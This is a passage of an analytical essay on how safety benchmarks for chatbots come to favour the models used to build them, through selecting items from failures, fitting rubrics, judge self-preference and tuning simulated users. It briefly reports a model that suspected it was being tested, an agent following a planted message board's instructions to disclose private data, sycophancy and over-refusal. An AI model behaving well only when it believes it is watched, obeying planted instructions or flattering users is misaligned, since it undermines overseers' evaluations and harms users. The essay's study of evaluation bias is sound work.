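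Phang and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. Five people had labelled each MNLI test item, and on average 88.5 per cent of them agreed with the official label. Among the items left after the strongest filter, agreement fell to 73.2 per cent. The figures for SNLI were almost the same. They couldn't tell whether the leftover items were truly difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more human judgements on such items and testing whether models can predict how people's opinions divide.

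In a safety test, many of the disputed items will be requests that some people would want a chatbot to help with and others wouldn't. If the builders count any help as a failure, a model that helps with these requests will fail those items, and choosing items that the model fails will fill the test with them. The ranking then depends heavily on which requests the builders think a chatbot should refuse.

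### The case for hunting failures

Safety testers still have a good reason to select items this way, because harder requests can reveal a difference between models with a much smaller sample. Suppose one model fails 1 per cent of ordinary requests and another fails 2 per cent. A tester would need roughly 2,300 requests per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With harder requests, on which the same models fail 20 and 40 per cent of the time, about 80 per model would be enough. But the comparison is fair only if the choice of hard requests didn't favour either model.

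Fairness matters less if nobody is comparing models. A company that wants to find and fix its own model's failures should look where that model is weak, and it loses nothing if the resulting prompts are unfair to that model.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of search. For safety, GPT-4 proposed categories of harmful request and wrote ten prompts for each. A target model answered them, and GPT-4 used the results to propose categories that the model might refuse less often. The search ran for ten rounds of ten categories. On the finished set, models gave harmful answers 38 per cent of the time on average, compared with 28 per cent on HarmBench, an existing set of harmful requests. Human raters judged 98.4 per cent of the new prompts harmful, so few of these failures involved borderline requests.

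The search did find weaknesses. Li and colleagues report one kind of request that every model except Claude 3 handled badly, and another that none of them handled well. The ranking is harder to interpret, because four of the ten rated models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B) were also targets in the search. Of the other six, only the two Llama models came from a company with no model among the targets. In the published algorithm, the final choice among categories also uses the average result of all the models being rated, which would leave no held-out model.

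Li and colleagues checked whether the topics they had found were hard, or only GPT-4's questions about them, but they did this only for their knowledge tests, not the safety prompts. Human writers wrote new questions on the same topics in economics, science and history. Averaged over the three subjects, the best model got 41 per cent of AutoBencher's questions wrong, 22 per cent of the human-written ones and 19 per cent of those in existing tests. Most of the extra difficulty therefore disappeared with the new questions. GPT-4's wording may have caused it, or the human writers may have written easier questions.

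The same selection can have the opposite effect in tests of excessive caution. XSTest, one such test, includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. If builders keep the harmless prompts that certain models refuse, as in the hard subset of the larger OR-Bench, those models will look more overcautious than equally cautious held-out ones. A model used to build both a test of harmful compliance and a test of excessive caution could therefore look too permissive on the first and too strict on the second.

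### Old attacks on new models

Selected items can stay in use longer than the models they were aimed at. Anthropic released a large collection of conversations in which people had tried to get 12 configurations of its own models to misbehave. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a Stanford project that runs many models through the same five safety tests, uses this collection for one of them. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page of item-by-item results from the HELM Safety leaderboard, covers 995 of the items and 81 models.

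People who attack a model in conversation can react to its replies, so the prompts partly reflect how those 12 configurations behaved. This might disadvantage later Anthropic models if they inherited some of the old weaknesses. It might equally help them, since a company that has studied attacks on its own models has probably worked on resisting those attacks. The leaderboard can't separate the two effects.

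Choosing items that certain models fail may make little difference to the ranking by now. AIMS lists the test as saturated: scores are too close to the ceiling to separate the models well. Kaiyom and colleagues had already warned of possible saturation after seeing high scores in their first version, which covered 24 models. Selecting items that models fail makes a test hard for the models available at the time, but the effect wears off as models improve. Ovcharov conjectures that each round of filtering will fail against the next generation of models in much the same way.

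### Do several filters solve the problem?

Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied group of models as filters, so that no single model bears the whole disadvantage. To see how far this helps, suppose there are 1,000 candidate prompts and all models are equally safe. All models fail the same 50 prompts, and each model also fails 50 others that no other model fails.

With one filter model, the builders keep 100 prompts. The filter model fails all of them, and a held-out model fails 50. With five filter models, the builders keep every prompt that at least one of the five fails, for a total of 300. Each of the five fails 100 of these (33 per cent), and a held-out model fails 50 (17 per cent). The five can now be compared fairly with one another, and the gap between them and the held-out model has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 17. But they still appear to fail twice as often as an equally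 safe model that wasn't used to choose the prompts.

A stricter rule would keep only prompts that all five models fail. That removes the gap in this example, but the 50 remaining prompts can't rank the models because every model fails them. Real models' failures overlap less neatly, so a rule in between may be a workable compromise. The variety of the filter models also matters. The four used to select SimpleQA's questions all came from one company, and probably shared more weaknesses than four models from different companies would. Phang and colleagues add that a group of filters costs more to run and would still collect disputed items, since every filter they tried had done so.

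*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for this bias in a safety test with several filters. The test measures whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. The team began with 3,350 questions, kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused, and built longer conversations from them. Selecting for refusals, the desired behaviour, should raise the scores of the five filter models and their relatives.

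Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five families used to filter the items with three models from other companies. The 15 averaged about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Claude and GPT models accounted for the lead, while Gemini and DeepSeek models, also from filter families, scored below the three outside models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect real differences in safety.

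With only three outside models, that test could easily have missed a bias of half a point or more, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge its low power. The comparison also doesn't show whether a family scores well because it helped choose the questions or because its models are safer. Running the same models on the 1,415 discarded questions would help separate these explanations. If the filter families' lead were much larger on the kept questions than on the discarded ones, selection would be the likely cause.

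## What can a test built from past failures say about the next model?

A test built from an older model's failures can show whether a newer model still makes the same mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the newer model is safer overall, because the builders looked for conversations that the older model handled badly, and nobody has yet looked for ones that the newer model handles badly.

OpenAI's tests are a useful case because the company has run them on several models in a row. It describes the tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

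### The Production Benchmarks

The main set, the Production Benchmarks, first appeared in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025). OpenAI built it because an older test of requests for forbidden content had become too easy. ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, scored perfectly in six of that test's eight categories. The new set is harder and uses long conversations in several languages, with language models as judges. OpenAI called the conversations "representative of production data", meaning what real users send. ChatGPT agent scored higher than o3, an earlier model in the same family, in all 11 categories of the new set.

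The description was the same a month later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), but it had changed by the following April, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the conversations as representing only "challenging examples from production data". OpenAI explains that it built the tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", which is failure-based selection, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI may have begun selecting failures between the two descriptions, or it may have done so from the start and only explained it later.

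The newer wording has stayed in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) added a warning against comparing scores across cards, because the company's policies, judges and data change. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and applied it to a model's actions as well as its replies.

OpenAI doesn't name the "existing models" or say when it collected their failures, and the direction of any bias depends on both. If it collected all the failures before July 2025, GPT-5.1 and every later model are held out, and comparisons among them are reasonably fair. If it adds the current model's failures before each release, every comparison between the current model and its successor is between a development model and a held-out one.

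### Two very different harassment rates

GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on harassment in the Production Benchmarks, so the judge marked 17.8 per cent of its responses unsafe. In the same card, OpenAI estimates that, without its other safeguards, about 0.056 per cent of GPT-5.5's turns in representative traffic would potentially violate its harassment policy. Both figures can be right, even though the second is more than 300 times smaller.

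The 17.8 per cent is a share of difficult conversations that OpenAI picked to test for harassment, while the 0.056 per cent is a share of all turns, including requests for recipes or spreadsheet help. If every violation came from conversations as difficult as the ones in the benchmark, such conversations would make up about 0.3 per cent of traffic. Some violations probably come from conversations unlike any in the benchmark, and the benchmark score does not measure those.

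No standard factor converts a failure rate on a test into a failure rate in normal traffic. For a fairness test in the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI judged the prompts to be about ten times as challenging as normal traffic and divided the result by ten. Dividing GPT-5.5's harassment figure by ten would give 1.8 per cent, still about 32 times the estimate from traffic.

### Progress that comes from the choice of items

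In the earlier example of two equally safe models, A failed 40 per cent of the items chosen from its own failures when retested, and B failed 30 per cent. If A is a company's old model and B is its successor, the company would report a ten-point improvement.

If the company then builds its next test from B's failures, the model after B could look ten points better again. The company could report the same progress at every release while its users saw no change. Regression to the mean would make the apparent gains even larger if the company didn't rerun the old model each time.

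OpenAI acknowledges this kind of disadvantage for one test in the GPT-6 Astra card, a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). Attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to defeat past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI calls "expected" because the prompts targeted past models. It still attributes Astra's high scores to better training.

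Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. That helps rule out that Astra had simply learned the attacks, but the test is still unfair to the older models because the attacks targeted them. OpenAI's other jailbreak test is fairer to them because its attackers adapt to the replies of whichever model they face. Astra did better than its predecessors on that test too, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

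Another test in the card is closer to the tuning in the invented distress benchmark. An agent doing a browsing task finds a message board that encourages it to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. OpenAI "repeatedly revised" the scenario to draw out bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in 52 per cent of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't say which model's behaviour guided the revisions. If it was Sol's, the result shows that Astra resists a scenario that works on Sol, and the same effort spent revising it against Astra might produce one that works on Astra.

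Newer models don't always score higher on selected items. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main, the faster of its two main GPT-5 models, did worse than GPT-4o in several categories of the Production Benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5.4 in six of nine categories, although most of those drops weren't statistically significant. If the choice of items favours newer models, a clear drop is stronger evidence of a real change than a rise of the same size.

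A test made of difficult messages can also get the trend about right. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that could provoke it. On this test, gpt-5-main scored 64 per cent lower than GPT-4o. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. OpenAI doesn't say that it chose the messages because GPT-4o had failed them. If it didn't, that may explain why the two measurements agree so well.

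### The older model's score can move too

Even without selection, a comparison between successive models is only as reliable as the older model's score. The table gives the percentage of safe responses in four categories of the Production Benchmarks, as reported in the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 card of July.

| Category | GPT-5.4, both cards | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, July |
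|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 97.1 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Hate | 94.3 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 98.7 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Gore | 83.1 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 70.8 |

On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol does better than GPT-5.5 using the July score but worse using the April score. The reverse is true for hate, partly because OpenAI traced the low April score to translation requests that didn't break its rules.

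GPT-5.5's scores changed in seven of the eight categories that appear in both cards. The 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in those categories are identical to three decimal places, even for hate, which OpenAI merged with harassment between the two cards. Models' answers vary from run to run, so OpenAI probably carried these scores over instead of running the three models again. OpenAI says it takes comparison values from recent versions of earlier models, so GPT-5.5's new scores may reflect an updated model. They may also reflect a changed judge or changed items, in which case the July table compares scores from slightly different tests.

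### Errors that users had flagged

OpenAI has also begun to build its test for hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, from past failures. For GPT-5 it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, but by GPT-5.5 it was using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it made more claims per response.

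GPT-5.4 very likely answered the flagged conversations afresh, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright. The conversations came from users of several earlier models, so GPT-5.4 can't have produced all of the original answers. Comparing GPT-5.5's new answers with the original flagged ones would also have been close to meaningless, since nearly every flagged answer contains an error.

Even with a fresh run, the flagged conversations probably include many questions that are unusually hard for the earlier models. The conversations also leave out errors that users didn't notice, so a new model whose mistakes are more plausible wouldn't necessarily do worse on the test.

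For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports whether the model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. This measure favours newer models more strongly than the first. Suppose an old and a new model each make some error in 40 per cent of the flagged conversations. The old model tends to make the same mistake each time, so it repeats the flagged error in 30 per cent of the conversations, while the new model makes different mistakes and repeats the flagged one in only 10 per cent. The new model would look three times better on this measure without being any more accurate.

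OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol roughly fit this pattern. Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The drop in repeated errors matters to the people who complained about them, but the smaller improvement is the better guide to whether Sol is more accurate. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors of any kind than Sol, which is harder to explain by the choice of conversations.

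Both kinds of test remain in use. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on challenging prompts and on cases that users flagged.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

To produce the 0.056 per cent estimate before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.4 traffic, rather than choosing them by their failures, and removed details that could identify the users. It deleted the last reply in each conversation, had GPT-5.5 write a new one, and used software to label the new replies. This method needs many conversations because serious failures are rare. At a rate of 0.056 per cent, a sample of 10,000 turns would contain only five or six violations. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to study the method on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

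Replay removes only some of the older model's influence. GPT-5.4 wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, and the user was responding to them. Replaying only the last turn won't show whether GPT-5.5 would have calmed an angry user in its first reply, or provoked a calm one.

OpenAI lists other problems in the GPT-5.5 card. User requests and the company's own processing change over time, and the company can't fully reconstruct the setting of every conversation. To test for such errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The resulting rates should have matched GPT-5.4's real ones, but some differed enough for OpenAI to warn of "significant biases".

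For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the old and new models on the same GPT-5.5 conversations and compared the results, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out. This comparison predicted about the same overall level of violations for both models, with no significant change in harassment. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated harassment rate was 8.6 per 100,000 turns, less than a sixth of the 56 per 100,000 reported for GPT-5.5 in its own card, but the two estimates aren't comparable because OpenAI had changed its procedure so much. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for the rarer kinds of violation.

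The forecasts have matched what happened after release fairly well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers found that replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4. Replay also generally predicted real rates better than traditional evaluations did, including tests made from deliberately difficult user conversations.

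Replay also supports part of OpenAI's case that GPT-6 Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models continued the same 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, so it might sometimes have behaved well because it thought it was being tested. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour.

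The evidence on Astra is less direct for harmful content in ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than Sol, based on challenging requests from users and from people hired to attack the model. Unlike the two cards before it, the Astra card has no replay of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so readers can't check whether the improvement on hard cases also appears in everyday use.

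Outside researchers usually can't run that check because, as OpenAI points out, companies generally can't share users' private conversations. OpenAI has tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute.

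## How does a scoring rubric come to fit the models it was written on?

Builders usually correct a rubric by reading transcripts and looking for verdicts that seem wrong, so their corrections address what the models in those transcripts tended to say. As a result, a model that behaves just as safely but uses different words can lose points, and faults that the original models didn't show can go unpenalized.

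### Exceptions and criteria taken from one model

In the invented test of chatbots talking to people in distress, one criterion fails any reply that discusses methods of self-harm. The group finds six conversations that A failed only because it suggested asking a friend to look after the user's medication overnight. This is good advice because it keeps something dangerous out of reach, so the group adds an exception for replies that suggest asking a trusted person to look after medication.

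B gives equally good advice, but it tells users to take their spare tablets back to the pharmacy. Its replies don't mention a trusted person, so a judge that applies the exception literally still fails them. If each chatbot originally failed 12 of the 60 conversations, and six of those failures were of this kind, A now fails six and B still fails 12. A broader exception, for any advice that puts distance between the user and the means of self-harm, would have helped both. But a group that has read only A's transcripts has no evidence that its wording is too narrow.

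Scoring by fixed phrases is the extreme case of fitting a rubric to the models it was written on. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that a detector that searches replies for such phrases missed most of the unsafe replies and most of the softly worded refusals.

Reading only A's transcripts can also count against A, as the helpline criterion counted against B. Suppose A sometimes lectures the user and sometimes ends the conversation too early, and the group writes a criterion for each fault. B's typical fault is promising to keep the user's suicidal thoughts secret, which no criterion mentions. If each chatbot mishandles 12 conversations, but the rubric covers all of A's failures and only four of B's, the published table will show 12 failures for A and four for B.

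### Criteria that shift during grading

Grading changes people's idea of a good answer, even when they aren't trying to rank anything. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine people who build products with language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. A software tool suggested criteria for judging its outputs, and the participants edited the criteria and marked outputs as good or bad.

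Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. If they had been reading outputs from a model that always listed only proper nouns, they would probably have kept the strict rule, and GPT-3.5-Turbo would have scored worse under it.

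Shankar and colleagues doubted that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they were grading. The researchers warn that replacing the model can make the criteria shift again. Participants graded outputs from only one model, so the study doesn't measure how much these shifts could change a ranking of models.

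Some drift in the criteria is an improvement, since people often can't list everything they care about until they see it go wrong. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that participants added criteria about formatting and readability after reading outputs, and asks whether they had really changed their minds or were reacting to those outputs. Showing graders a second model's outputs would help answer that, because a criterion that still seems right to them is probably one they care about in general.

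Some newer systems automate the process. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes training rubrics that gain criteria as the model's errors are found. This makes sense in training, where the aim is to correct that model. *Rubricon* (2026), which is meant for both training and evaluation, drafts five rubrics for each prompt and keeps the one under which sample answers from strong models outscore those from weak models by the most. If someone then ranked the same models by those answers, part of the strong models' lead would come from how the rubrics were selected. Adding more prompts wouldn't average out this effect, because Rubricon selects a new rubric in the same way for each one.

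### The same answers under different rubrics

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much the writer of a rubric matters. The team trains AI agents to use software tools safely and rewards them according to a rubric that GPT-5.1 writes for each task. As a check, they had GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 each write rubrics for 200 tasks. People then corrected GPT-5.1's rubrics to make a fourth set. The team applied all four sets to the same agent runs. Code checks every type of criterion except one, so nearly all of the variation in scores comes from the rubrics rather than a judge.

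The first three rows of the table show how far, on average, the score under each model's rubrics was from the score under the human-corrected rubrics. The last row shows the average difference in score between repeated sets of rubrics from GPT-5.1. Scores run from roughly −1 to 1. "Sensitive" tasks are legitimate requests that carry a high risk of accidental harm.

| Rubrics compared | Harmless tasks | Sensitive tasks | Harmful tasks | Weighted average |
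|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and human-corrected | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and human-corrected | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3.5 and human-corrected | 0.110 | 0.247 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 again | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.120 |

Loye and colleagues take GPT-5.1's low average difference from the human-corrected rubrics as support for using its rubrics. But the human-corrected rubrics were edited copies of GPT-5.1's own, which gave it an advantage. Qwen3.5 still came closer on harmless tasks. In the last row, two sets of rubrics that the same model wrote from the same instructions differed about as much as any model's set differed from the human-corrected version. Picking a draft after seeing the scores could therefore bias the result here too.

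The three models' rubrics differed most from the human version on sensitive tasks, where a safe answer is hardest to define. The human version was also generally stricter. The team didn't test whether a model's rubrics give higher scores to related models.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, varied the kind of instructions instead of the writer. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, has a separate rubric for each of its 3,489 prompts. Three models judged 236 answers that human experts had also labelled. With a generic instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe", Hy3 agreed with the experts on 87 per cent of the answers, Qwen3.5-9B on 85 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 81. With the rubrics, agreement rose to 95, 90 and 89 per cent.

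The rubrics don't seem to suit Hy3 in particular, even though it wrote them. Hy3 did best with them, but it had also done best with the generic instruction, and DeepSeek gained slightly more from the rubrics than Hy3 did. Hy3 wrote each rubric from the prompt and a written policy, without seeing any model's answer to that prompt. This rules out the kind of fit in the medication example, where the exception came from A's replies.

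Rubrics also made DiagSafe's judges agree more with one another, but judges can make the same mistakes. With the rubrics, DeepSeek and Qwen agreed on 94.6 per cent of verdicts across all the tested models, though each matched the human experts on only about 90 per cent of the smaller sample.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which a language model rewrote the rubric clauses that five judges disagreed on most. The rewrites clearly increased agreement among the judges on one of three datasets, but didn't detectably increase their agreement with human raters on any. A group that revises its rubric until its judges agree therefore can't take that agreement as a sign that the revisions were right.

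### Checking only the surprising scores

Repairs to a rubric often start with a surprising score. In the GPT-5.5 system card, for example, OpenAI traced the model's low hate score in the Production Benchmarks, 0.868, to permitted translation requests. It left the score in the results table and put the explanation in a footnote.

The explanation may well be right, but none of the other 35 scores in the table has such a note. On extremism, GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 after three earlier models all scored 1.000. That drop from GPT-5.4 is as large as the one on hate, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it also read the conversations behind the extremism score. It also doesn't say whether translation requests had lowered the earlier models' hate scores, or whether anyone looked for unsafe replies that the judge had passed.

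The same card reports a possible rise in fabricated facts when GPT-5.5 replayed ordinary conversations. OpenAI suspects that its method of removing personal details caused false alarms, perhaps more for one model than the other, and says it will investigate. It offers no such explanation for the categories in which GPT-5.5 did better, although it warns that all these estimates are probably biased.

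Uneven checking can bias a score even if every correction is right. Suppose a model's results cover ten categories, and judging errors make five of the scores 3 points too low and the other five 3 points too high. The errors cancel, so the average is correct. If the builders investigate and correct only the low scores, the average ends up 1.5 points too high. If nobody investigates the scores of a held-out model with the same errors, its average stays correct and it appears 1.5 points worse by comparison.

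### A length penalty estimated on one company's models

Builders can also tune the formula that turns verdicts into a score. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, scores answers against criteria that doctors wrote, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. It estimated the rate by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings.

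Adjusting for length moved GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the five models in the card, 64.2, to the lowest, 50.9, because its answers averaged 4,222 characters. GPT-5.5 went from 5.8 points behind GPT-5.1 to 5.6 points ahead.

Some correction for length is reasonable, but the right amount depends on how a model uses the extra space. If someone applies the same rate to another company's model, whose answers average 4,000 characters, that model loses 12 points. If the extra text raised its score by only 1.5 points per 500 characters, it should have lost six, so its adjusted score is six points too low. If the extra text raised its score by 4.5 points per 500 characters, it should have lost 18, so its adjusted score is six points too high. The rate hardly matters for a model whose answers are close to 2,000 characters.

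The card applies the adjustment only to OpenAI's models, so it doesn't disadvantage any competitor there. Anyone using the adjustment to compare companies would need to check the rate for other companies' models, which the card doesn't give.

### Judges that prefer their own family's answers

A judge can favour some models even when the rubric doesn't. To tell the two biases apart, researchers can rescore the same answers after swapping only the rubric or only the judge. If the ranking changes, whichever one they swapped is responsible.

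When a judge prefers its own family's answers, it may be biased, or those answers may simply be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older families of open models judge pairs of answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. They then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, and found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6.

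Newer models also favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this preference. It persisted when the researchers removed the rubric, so the rubric can't have been its only source. The preference was about half as large in longer conversations with simulated patients.

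A model acting as judge can favor its own output even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a particular test. When GPT-5 judged code that had failed a test, it was 20 times as likely to pass its own code by mistake as code from unrelated models. The ratio was smaller among problems of similar difficulty, but mostly stayed above seven. Several other judges showed little or no preference.

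On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points relative to how it treated other models, and that a small Gemma model raised its own by nearly 11. The preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and for criteria about communication or referring people to emergency care. The invented distress test consists largely of such criteria. In their experiments, taking a majority vote among judges from several families reduced the preference but didn't eliminate it.

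### Agreement with people on one model's answers

Builders usually defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. If they have adjusted its instructions until it matches the raters on model A's answers, it should also agree well with them on new answers from A. It may still agree poorly on model B's answers, because B's unsafe answers can look different from the ones the builders used.

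Overall agreement with human raters is a weak check for this bias when most answers are safe. Suppose models A and B each give 1,000 answers, including 100 unsafe ones, and the judge wrongly fails 18 of each model's safe answers. After tuning, it catches 95 of A's unsafe answers but only 70 of B's. The judge therefore reports a failure rate of 11.3 per cent for A and 8.8 per cent for B, although the two are equally unsafe. Yet it agrees with human raters on 95.2 per cent of B's answers, which most readers would find reassuring.

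A judge's accuracy can depend on which model it is judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs became less accurate on other models' outputs, and that many did little better than guessing on some models. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked one another's feedback on faulty computer programs. Most of them recognised more than 96 per cent of the good feedback but less than 25 per cent of the bad, and the size of a judge's error depended on which model's feedback it was checking.

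Published validations often pool results from different models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human raters on 95 to 96 per cent of 100 examples drawn from five models. If each model supplied 20 examples, the judge could have agreed with the raters on every example from four models and on only 15 from the fifth, and the total would still be 95. Li and colleagues also give a single figure for each of DiagSafe's judges, covering answers from all the models.

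In a better check, people label enough answers from every rated model, including answers the judge passed, and report the judge's misses and false alarms separately for each model. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* does part of this. Its judge came from a company whose models weren't being tested, and a second judge from another company rescored 250 responses, 50 from each of the five models.

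Evaluators should also measure a judge's agreement with human raters separately for each criterion. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional and distressed users, compared three judges with human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on safety, but only from 0.17 to 0.57 on empathy. A group that validated its judge only on safety would have little reason to trust that judge's empathy scores.

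## How do simulated users come to fit the models they were tried on?

Builders usually try a simulated user on a few chatbots, read the conversations and revise the simulated user's instructions. If they keep revising until one chatbot fails, the finished simulated user targets that chatbot's weaknesses, and other chatbots may handle it easily. In published experiments, changing how the simulated user behaves, or which model plays it, has shifted results by ten points or more. None of those experiments measured how much tuning a simulated user on one chatbot changes a ranking.

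### One conversation, turn by turn

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika, an app that offers people an artificial friend or partner. They wrote nine personas of people at risk, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress, and ran each one in five steps:

1. The model that plays the user chats with Replika about family, work and hobbies for 40 exchanges, because companion apps often treat a new account differently from an established one.
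2. The user model receives a scenario, such as drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, and drafts a message.
3. A second program scores the draft from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the persona, the scenario and the recent conversation. If the score is below 0.8, the user model tries again with the program's advice, up to twice.
4. The message goes to Replika, and the user model reads Replika's reply before it drafts the next message.
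5. The scenario ends after at most 15 turns, and another language model labels each of Replika's replies as harmful or not.

The program in step 3 sent back about a quarter of the drafts. It checked only whether each draft suited the persona, so it didn't push the conversation towards a failure. But builders can change almost everything else after reading a few trial conversations.

Benchmark designers can change how vulnerable a persona is, for example. Replika's replies were harmful in 26.6 per cent of exchanges with the eating-disorder personas and 7.3 per cent of those with the anxiety personas. Replika gave no harmful replies in the four scenarios written specially for anxiety. Dropping those scenarios as uninformative would be failure-based selection, with Replika as the development model.

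Builders also decide how hard the simulated user pushes and when it gives up. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these choices on 18 chatbots that talked to simulated teenagers. Whenever a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking.

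When the simulated teenager pushed back, the failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental illness and 9.7 on advice about medication. When the chatbot suggested outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence was 17.6 points higher if the teenager declined than if the teenager agreed. Failures on the first three criteria rose for more than 80 per cent of the chatbots, but not all, so a more stubborn persona can change the gaps between chatbots as well as the average failure rate.

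Most tests don't show this effect because each scenario has only one kind of user. Mock and colleagues compared their test with six others for young people, including KORA, which covers children aged 7 to 17. None of the six included matched versions of a scenario with different user behavior.

Builders also often choose the conversation length after a trial. For example, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that most pilot conversations of 10 to 30 turns had converged by about turn 15, so the final test used 20. That saves money and is probably sensible for the chatbots in the pilot, but a different chatbot that responds safely for 20 turns and fails at turn 25 would pass.

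### Revising a persona until A slips

Suppose the group from the invented example wants a harder version of its unemployed warehouse worker, and tries each draft on chatbot A. In the first draft, the worker says that everything feels pointless, and A rightly asks about suicide. In the second, the worker laughs off the question and A asks again. In the third, the worker thanks A for being the only one who doesn't make a fuss, and A stops asking, so the group keeps that draft.

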